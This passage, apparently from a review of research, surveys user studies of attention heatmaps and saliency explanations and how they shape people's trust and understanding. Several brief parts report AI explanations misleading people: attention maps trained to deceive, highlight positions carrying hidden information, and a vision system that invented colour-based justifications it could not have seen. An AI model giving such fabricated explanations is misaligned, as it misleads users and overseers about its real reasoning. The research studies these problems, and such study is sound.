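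Comparisons between displays are safer if every expert used all of them, because a harsh rater is then harsh about each. But experts may also differ in which display they prefer. If the five experts chose at random between background colour and bars, the chance that they would all agree on one or the other is 1 in 16, so even unanimous agreement would miss the usual 5% threshold for significance. The experts disliked bars consistently across the four types of article, but these four results are not independent because they come from the same people.

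The more important limit is that the paper doesn't compare the experts' accuracy or speed across the displays. The experts labelled every abstract, so one could compare their labels with reference labels to see whether highlights helped them correct the model's mistakes. Without such a comparison, the study can't show whether highlights improved the experts' work, which they could have done despite their low ratings.

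### Do ratings predict performance?

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, checked whether people's ratings of explanations show how much the explanations help them. Participants saw an input, the model's answer and an explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how well the explanation showed the reason for the answer. They then predicted the model's answer to an edited version of the input. None of the five kinds of explanation used attention weights.

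The ratings had no detectable relationship with the rate of correct predictions. The 95% confidence interval for the change associated with raising a rating from 4 to 5 was −2.9 to 5.2 percentage points for film reviews and −2.6 to 5.3 points for records about people's incomes. A moderate relationship is still possible, since five points per rating step would add up to about 15 points between ratings of 3 and 6.

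The methods also ranked differently by rating than by measured benefit. Only the method that explained an answer by showing a similar known case significantly improved predictions about edited inputs, by 9.5 points. Participants rated it third of five for the reviews and last for the income records. They gave one of the highest ratings to a combination of all the methods, which had no clear benefit.

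People can even prefer an explanation that helps them less. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people judged from a photograph whether a meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. A simulated AI system, right 75% of the time, gave its own answer and explained it with either a list of the ingredients it had recognised or four similar meals. People trusted and preferred the list of ingredients but were better at noticing the system's errors when they saw the similar meals.

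In another experiment, people predicted the system's decision instead of making their own, and they preferred the similar meals. So opinions about an explanation may not carry over to another task, even one with the same pictures. Carvallo and colleagues at least collected their ratings during a realistic task.

### How people read coloured words

People have to read highlights correctly to benefit from them. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They showed people coloured sentences and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word had been to the model. If people read the colours as intended, they should give two equally dark words the same rating, whatever the words are.

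Each participant rated one word in each of 150 sentences:

| Experiment | Participants | Ratings | Supposed task of the model | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reviews | 50 | 7,500 | Judging sentiment | Random |
| German sentences | 25 | 3,750 | Checking facts | Random |
| English reviews, three displays | 60 | 9,000 | Judging sentiment | Integrated gradients |

None of the scores were attention weights, but the experiments concern how people interpret scores shown as colours, so similar errors are likely with attention heatmaps. Random scores also separated a word's colour from its meaning, whereas in a real heatmap words such as "superb" may be dark most of the time.

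Schuff and colleagues' statistical model handles repeated ratings better than a simple analysis of variance. It places each rating on a continuous scale and represents it as a sum of separate effects:

$$z = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + b$$

Each $f$ is a curve fitted to the data, and $b$ adjusts for the individual participant and sentence. A person who rates everything highly gets a higher $b$, which keeps that habit from looking like an effect of the words. The model also lets participants differ in how strongly they respond to colour.

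Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people broadly understood the heatmap. Other properties of the text also affected ratings, but only word length did so in all three experiments. In the English reviews with random scores, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. The researchers attribute the rise to the larger coloured area behind a longer word.

In the same experiment, participants rated strongly positive and strongly negative words higher than nearly neutral words of the same colour, which suggests that they partly judged which words would matter to them instead of answering the question asked. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because it was unclear why a full stop would matter. The effect of sentiment was not significant in the third experiment, so it is less certain than the effect of length.

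A word's position in the sentence mattered only in the German experiment, where capital letters also had a significant effect. Writing a word entirely in capitals raised $z$ by 1.91, and one step on the seven-point rating scale averaged about 1.73, so it added roughly one point to the rating, though this estimate is imprecise (p = 0.048). A capital first letter added about a quarter of a point.

People also judged colours relative to one another. In both experiments with random scores, the same colour got lower ratings in longer sentences. One participant rated a word 3 because its shade seemed to be the third darkest, although a word's rank doesn't indicate how large its score is. Ratings also rose during the session, perhaps because people kept their early ratings low to leave room for darker words.

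Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, again found the effects of length and order in two experiments with Wikipedia sentences, one with 64 people and one with 36. They also found that the colour of a neighbouring word affects how important a word seems. With random scores, a dark "New" made "York" seem more important, while a dark neighbour from outside the phrase made a word seem less important. With scores from another attribution method, the influence within a phrase came from the word on the right instead, so the exact pattern is uncertain.

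Some of these effects may not be mistakes. Participants rated how important a word was to the model, not how dark it looked, so someone who saw a red full stop could reasonably doubt the heatmap and lower the rating. Schuff and colleagues accept that there is no correct rating to compare against. The effect of word length is harder to defend, because it weakens or disappears when the display changes.

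### Two ways to correct the reading

In their third experiment, Schuff and colleagues compared the ordinary heatmap with two alternatives. Every participant saw 50 sentences in each display.

The first alternative adjusts the colours to compensate for the errors that people are likely to make. Let $u(s, x)$ be the importance that the statistical model expects people to see in a word with colour strength $s$ and other properties $x$. For a word with an original colour strength of $s$ and an adjusted one of $s'$, the predicted error is

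$$b = u(s', x) - u(s, x_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x_{\text{ref}}$ describes a neutral reference word. If $b$ is positive, people will probably overrate the word, so the program makes it slightly paler. If $b$ is negative, the program makes it darker. It goes through the sentence many times, because changing one colour affects how people see the others. In one example, "thanks" became paler and the words around it darker.

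The second alternative replaces the colours with bars in a separate area, on a fixed scale from 0 to 1. A long word then gets no more space than a short one, and readers can see how far a score is from the maximum.

Bars removed the effect of word length. Because the text was the same kind of review as before, this supports the idea that people had been responding to the size of the coloured area rather than assuming that long words matter more. Most of the other effects remained, including the tendency to judge a word by its rank in the sentence, which the researchers had expected bars to remove.

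Corrected colours removed the drift in ratings over the session, although the drift was not significant for the ordinary heatmap in that experiment. The correction also changed the effect of word length to one that Schuff and colleagues consider equally distorting.

### Why the most accurate display was the least popular

Bars removed a distortion in Schuff and colleagues' experiment but were the least popular display in Carvallo and colleagues' study. These results are compatible because the participants used the bars for different purposes. Schuff and colleagues asked about a single word in a short review sentence, so people had a reason to look closely at one bar. The medical experts had to classify a whole abstract, and a bar under every word gave them many small lengths to compare. Dark colour is easier to spot at a glance, even if its exact shade is hard to judge.

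Schuff and colleagues kept their bars apart from the text, while Carvallo and colleagues put each bar directly under its word, where it may get in the way of reading. If a bar's maximum length was the width of its word, a long word would have had a longer bar than a short word with the same weight, which would bring back the length distortion.

A designer can't choose between colour and bars from these two studies alone, because neither tested which display led to better decisions. One measured how people read individual scores, and the other measured how much experts liked the displays. Reading the scores more accurately would help with those decisions only if the attention weights contained information the experts needed.

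## Why heatmaps convince readers when they add little predictive help

Attention heatmaps don't convince everyone. Medical experts in Carvallo and colleagues' study rated them unhelpful, and students in Akula and Zhu's study rated attribution heatmaps very low for usefulness. But the legal editors who worked with attention highlights said they trusted the summaries more, and in some other experiments, people who saw highlights relied more on a model's answers without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

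Heatmaps may persuade readers for several reasons, even though they do little to improve people's predictions. Readers may see sensible evidence highlighted and conclude that the model reasoned well. They may work out how that evidence leads to the answer, then credit the model with their own reasoning. Anything that looks like an explanation may raise trust, whatever it contains. Readers may also fill the gaps in a heatmap with what they already believe about the task.

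Each of these explanations could be partly true. Researchers have used attention heatmaps to study the appeal of sensible evidence, but have barely used them to test the explanations based on invented reasoning or a general rise in trust. All the evidence on prior beliefs comes from studies of other displays.

### Does colour in the right place earn trust?

People who see an attention map in visual question answering seem to expect a correct answer when the map highlights the relevant region. The map's own effect on this expectation is hard to isolate, because the picture, answer and map all change from question to question. A cleaner test would keep the model's answer the same and change only the map's colours.

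In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested attribution heatmaps by asking 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Some workers guessed without help, and others first saw a neural network's guess. Three groups also saw a heatmap, but the guess always came from the same network.

One of these groups saw good maps, which the researchers calculated from that network with integrated gradients. The colours mostly fell on lines in the face and around the eyes, nose and mouth. Another group saw maps from a faulty network. Chu and colleagues had trained it on photographs whose backgrounds they had made brighter for older people, so its maps often coloured the background as well as the face. The last group saw random blotches near the edge of the picture, away from the face.

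| Shown to participants | Average error in years | Rating of the maps (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Network's guess | 8.4 | – |
| Guess and good map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Guess and faulty network's map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Seeing the network's guess made people more accurate. Adding a map of any kind did not significantly change their accuracy or their trust, which Chu and colleagues measured as the distance between a person's guess and the network's. The same was true when they looked only at photographs on which the network did badly.

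This is strong evidence against the idea that people decide how far to trust a model by checking what the heatmap highlights. If they did, a map that highlighted the wall behind somebody's head should have lowered their trust. Some participants did notice the problem, including one who remarked that the network was poor at finding the face but went along with its guesses because the ages sounded mostly right. People may not have needed the map to judge a guess, since anyone can look at a face and see whether "42" is absurd.

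When the network's guess was far off and people would have done well on their own, seeing the guess made them less accurate, even with a good heatmap beside it.

The trial doesn't rule out a moderate effect on trust. Based on the confidence intervals, good maps could have brought people's guesses up to 1.08 years closer to the network's, and random maps could have pushed them up to 1.48 years further away. Chu and colleagues note that effects of this size would be 30–40% of the average distance between the two without a map. They planned for 546 guesses per group to detect a one-year difference and collected about 828, but each person made about ten guesses, which may not be independent. If a tenth of the variation lay between people, 828 guesses would carry about as much information as 436 independent ones.

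The ratings are harder to interpret because a single survey question asked both how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. Someone who found a heatmap easy to read but senseless had no good way to answer. Random maps scored only 0.66 points lower than good ones, which suggests that many people will call almost any heatmap reasonable, but some may have been rating how easy the maps were to read.

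### From "looked here" to "concluded this"

Even an accurate heatmap shows only where the model attended, so readers have to infer how the model used that information. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg use ideas from social psychology to explain how this inference can go wrong. They distinguish causal attribution, which identifies the chain of events that led to a decision, from social attribution, in which people read beliefs and intentions into those events.

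People readily attribute human thoughts and feelings to objects and programs. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel in which people attributed emotions and intentions to animated shapes. Someone who sees a translation program always use the masculine form for "doctor" may conclude that it believes all doctors are men, although the program has no explicit beliefs.

Readers can interpret highlighted text in at least two ways. They may think that the model first selected the important words, as a summary of the text, and then based its prediction on them. Or they may think that it made the prediction first and then selected words as supporting evidence. Suppose a customer complains that a model ignored the word "sturdy" in a product review. A missing highlight confirms the complaint under the first interpretation, but under the second, "sturdy" may well have influenced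 the prediction without being highlighted as evidence.

Jacovi and Goldberg show that the first reading can be wrong even for a model designed to work that way, such as the toxicity model in Carton and colleagues' study. The second network in such a model receives only the selected words, but the first network receives the whole text and may in effect have already determined the prediction.

In their invented example, a film review mentions the history of Iran and says the writer was disappointed that the film was so short. The first network treats the review as negative because "Iran" often appears in negative reviews, but it has learned from human highlights to pass on "disappointed" instead. The second network receives that word and predicts "negative". A reader who sees "disappointed" highlighted infers a sensible reason for the prediction and never learns that changing "Iran" to "Hawaii"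 would have reversed it.

Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether highlights can carry hidden information by training a separate network to predict such models' decisions from the positions of the highlights, not the words. On film reviews with two labels, the network was right 69% of the time for one model and 54% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. On news articles with four labels, it was right 35% to 42% of the time for three models, compared with 25% for guessing. The positions therefore contained information about the decisions that few readers would think to look for. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the models used the positions to make their predictions.

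Their paper had no human participants, so it shows how readers could be misled but not how often they are. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) separates evidence from its interpretation. On this view, an attention weight has no meaning until somebody interprets it. A heatmap can therefore show the weights correctly while its reader draws a false conclusion from them.

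The closest experiment used written explanations, which state the reasoning that readers must infer from a heatmap. In *The Illusion of Competence*, 160 people rated systems that answered questions about pictures. Half saw only the answers, and half also saw an explanation of each answer. In half of the cases, the system received the picture in greyscale, while participants saw it in colour. The researchers chose questions that the systems answered correctly with the colour picture and wrongly with the greyscale one.

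The researchers had hoped that the explanations would expose the systems' inability to see colour, but the explanations mentioned colours anyway. When asked about the season in a summer picture, one system answered "fall" and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry, although it had received no colour information. Participants who saw explanations generally rated the systems as more competent, whether or not the answers were right. If people accept an invented reason that they read, they may be at least as willing to accept one they thought of themselves, but this experiment didn't test that.

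*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) found that an attention map can mislead people about what a model relies on. The other support for the claim that readers supply the missing step comes from theory and from studies of other displays.

### Random highlights and placebo explanations

If anything that looks like an explanation raises trust, meaningless colours should raise it too. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested this with genuine and fake reviews of Chicago hotels. Each group had 80 online workers, and each worker saw three examples and then judged 20 reviews. Workers without help were right 51.1% of the time, close to chance, while a simple linear model was right 87% of the time.

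Some groups saw the model's prediction. One of these also saw the ten words with the largest weights in the linear model, shaded blue according to weight. The single colour made the display look much like an attention heatmap, but the shading did not show attention weights. Another group saw the prediction with ten words highlighted at random.

Lai and Tan measured trust as the share of predictions that people followed. People followed 78.7% of predictions when shown the real highlights and 73.4% when shown random ones (p < 0.001). Both shares were significantly higher than the share among people who saw the prediction alone.

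One can estimate how much higher from people's accuracy. Let $H$ be their accuracy, $T$ the share of predictions they follow, $a$ the model's accuracy and $t_w$ the share of wrong predictions they follow. People are right when they follow a right prediction or reject a wrong one, so

$$T = H + (1-a)(2t_w - 1)$$

People who saw only the prediction were right 61.9% of the time. They also followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, so $t_w$ is at most $T$. The formula then gives a $T$ of at most about 66%. Random highlights therefore raised trust by at least seven points and real highlights by about five more, so more than half of the extra trust came from adding colour, regardless of where it was placed.

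With the real highlights, people were right 72.5% of the time. By the same formula, they must have followed about 79% of the model's right predictions and 74% of its wrong ones. The difference between these rates, which reflects how well their trust was calibrated, was not statistically significant. Their accuracy rose mainly because they followed a model that was usually right, and they would have reached 87% by following it every time.

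Lai and Tan argue that the extra five points show that people found valuable information in the weights. The real highlights may instead have fallen on words that looked more relevant, which would support the idea that people trust predictions more when the evidence seems sensible. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Numbers had a similar effect. Participants who were told that the model was about 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, trusted its predictions more than participants who were told nothing about its accuracy did. The extra trust largely disappeared when the researchers added that the model was right "5 out of 10 times". People apparently responded to the presence of a detail until the researchers explained what it meant.

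*The Illusion of Competence* describes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which highlighted words made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, right or wrong.

These results conflict with the age-guessing trial, in which random maps did not raise trust. Two differences might explain this. People in the hotel experiment could barely spot fake reviews, so they had little reason to resist any hint, whereas people in the age trial could judge ages for themselves. Chu and colleagues also told the groups that saw heatmaps how well the network performed, while people who saw highlights in the hotel experiment did not get this information. Stating the model's accuracy raised trust in the hotel experiment about as much as the highlights did, so in the age trial it may have left the heatmaps little to add.

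Chu and colleagues also presented the network as a fallible teammate called Pat, with a picture of a robot. This gave people no information about how the network worked, but their average error was 8.0 years, the same as with good heatmaps. Neither group's error differed significantly from that of people who saw only the network's guess, so this is weak evidence that the name and picture helped. It does show that heatmaps had no clear advantage over a name and picture.

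Attention displays have had mixed effects on trust. The two legal editors trusted summaries more with attention highlights, while people in the fake-news experiment agreed with the assistant less when they saw an attention heatmap. Neither study included random highlights for comparison, so it's unclear whether the attention weights themselves made any difference.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used a similar control, which they call a placebo explanation. Their 796 participants compared two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb rentals in New York, one trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. Participants saw bar charts of how much each feature, such as the number of bedrooms, affected each model's predictions, and chose the model they thought would be more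 accurate.

Some charts came from SHAP, which divides a model's prediction among its features, and others from two simple linear models, ridge and lasso. The placebo charts had random bars. Each person made ten comparisons, with either 19 or 27 features in the data.

| Source of the bars | Right choice: overall | Right choice: 19 features | Right choice: longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 61.6% | 52.6% | 69.5% |
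| Random | 54.8% | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Lasso | 54.2% | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| Ridge | 50.9% | 55.1% | 46.7% |

Random bars contain no information about the models, so people who relied on them should have been right half the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants instead chose the model with the smaller error shown on the screen, despite instructions not to rely on it. That rule would have been right in five of the ten comparisons with 19 features and six of the ten with the longer list, which closely matches the results.

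People had a 54% success rate with the lasso charts, but they also reached that rate with the placebo's random bars, so a researcher can't credit the lasso charts for it. SHAP did better, but almost all of its advantage came from the longer list. The experiment didn't measure trust and had no group without charts, so it can't show that a placebo makes people trust a model more. It supports only the narrower conclusion that people can make equally good decisions with real and fake explanations, because they may be relying on something else.

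### When readers already know the answer

Belief bias is people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. For example, the argument "all birds are animals, and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" is valid, but people often call it invalid because they know that birds fly. They accept the same argument about cats. Someone reading a heatmap may similarly judge the model by what they already think the answer should be.

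González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tested this with models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. One was an ordinary BERT model, and another was trained to follow the absurd rule of returning the first appearance in the passage of the question's last word. Participants predicted each model's answer and then saw the actual answer, so they had a chance to discover the rule.

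Some of the 123 participants saw ten highlighted words, chosen with plain gradients or integrated gradients, while they made their predictions. The results leave out each person's first 15 questions, which served as practice:

| Model | Highlights | Matched the model's answer | Matched the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 45% | 46% |
| Ordinary | Plain gradients | 79% | 81% |
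| Ordinary | Integrated gradients | 84% | 88% |
| Absurd rule | None | 16% | 48% |
| Absurd rule | Plain gradients | 69% | 6% |
| Absurd rule | Integrated gradients | 58% | 22% |

Without highlights, people trying to predict the model with the absurd rule gave the correct answer to the question three times as often as the model's answer, and they didn't improve with practice. They apparently kept answering the question themselves. With highlights, they predicted this model far better, and the improvement was statistically significant for both methods. People therefore relied on their prior beliefs when they had no other information, but good highlights could overcome those beliefs.

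The gain may come partly from the highlights giving away the answer rather than from an understanding of the rule, because they marked the words that mattered most for where the answer began and ended. González and colleagues recognised this danger and limited the highlights to ten words to reduce it.

The ordinary model's answers were mostly correct, so someone who used the highlights only to find the correct answer would also seem to understand the model. This is why researchers need models that behave strangely. Integrated gradients looked better than plain gradients on the ordinary model, but plain gradients were better on the model with the absurd rule.

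In a second experiment, 48 people saw highlights from two models side by side and chose the better model. When the choice was between the ordinary model and the one with the absurd rule, they chose correctly 89% of the time with plain gradients and 95% with integrated gradients. When the other model was a smaller and moderately weaker version of BERT, they chose correctly 85% of the time with plain gradients, but only 52% with integrated gradients. In that last group, about half of the comments described the highlighted words as irrelevant.

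González and colleagues conclude that people can rely on their beliefs when one model is obviously strange, but that the task is much harder when both models behave roughly as people expect. The task is still possible, as the 85% for plain gradients shows. Each combination of models and highlights had only 12 people, so the difference between the two methods could depend partly on who took part.

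Belief bias is hard to separate from the appeal of sensible evidence, because readers usually consider evidence sensible when they would have used it themselves. Either way, a heatmap that matches a reader's expectations seems to confirm that the model makes decisions the way the reader does. Nobody in these experiments saw attention weights. Pruthi and colleagues suspected that preconceptions interfered when people learned from attention highlights on film reviews, but they didn't test this.

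### The feeling of having understood

Many people believe they know how a bicycle works until somebody asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. One cause is that people can name the visible parts of a system and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. A heatmap might encourage the same mistake, since it shows which words or regions received the most weight but not how the model combined them.

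Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in people who studied predictions of whether borrowers would repay a loan. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with each fact about a borrower shaded red if it raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. Stronger colours marked larger effects, as measured by SHAP scores.

In an online study, 107 people examined a model's predictions without shading and then with it. They then wrote down how they thought the model worked, took an eight-question test about its predictions, and saw their results. After each step, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the different facts. In a second study, 40 people followed a similar procedure with a researcher present, but skipped the step without shading.

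| Rating given after | Online | With a researcher present |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without shading | 4.33 | – |
| Shaded table | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing an explanation | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Taking the test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online participants answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly on average. Guessing would have given 1.86, so they had learned something, but much less than they thought. By the end, 72% had lowered the rating they gave just after studying the shaded table.

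People had much of this false confidence before they saw the shading. They rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing only the predictions, and the shaded table added 0.42 points. Chromik and colleagues did not test people's understanding before showing the shading, so it is unclear whether their actual understanding grew by more or less than their confidence.

The drop in ratings at the end is also easy to explain, because anyone who expected to do well will lower their rating after learning that they got three out of eight questions right. The classic sign of the illusion, a drop when people try to explain the system, was clear only with a researcher present, when people also spent longer on their explanations (10.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.7 online). Someone who glances at a heatmap at work probably makes even less effort, and so may never discover what they don't understand.

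Simple displays may be especially prone to this problem. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) measured whether people understood what an explanation stated and whether they recognised what it left out. People found explanations easiest when they understood the stated information well but did poorly on what was missing. Participants considered feature-importance charts, among other displays, easy to understand and detailed enough, but they found a description of the model's whole structure too hard and not detailed enough.

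*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) regards the illusion of explanatory depth as the main bias behind such misreadings. It proposes combining complementary explanations, and warns that letting people explore a model interactively doesn't guarantee they will understand it.

People can also make the opposite mistake. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites an experiment in which explanations of a model's inner workings improved people's measured understanding without significantly changing how well they felt they understood it. None of this work on the feeling of understanding used attention weights. The shaded loan table looks most like an attention heatmap, but its two colours showed the direction of each effect, which an attention heatmap can't do.
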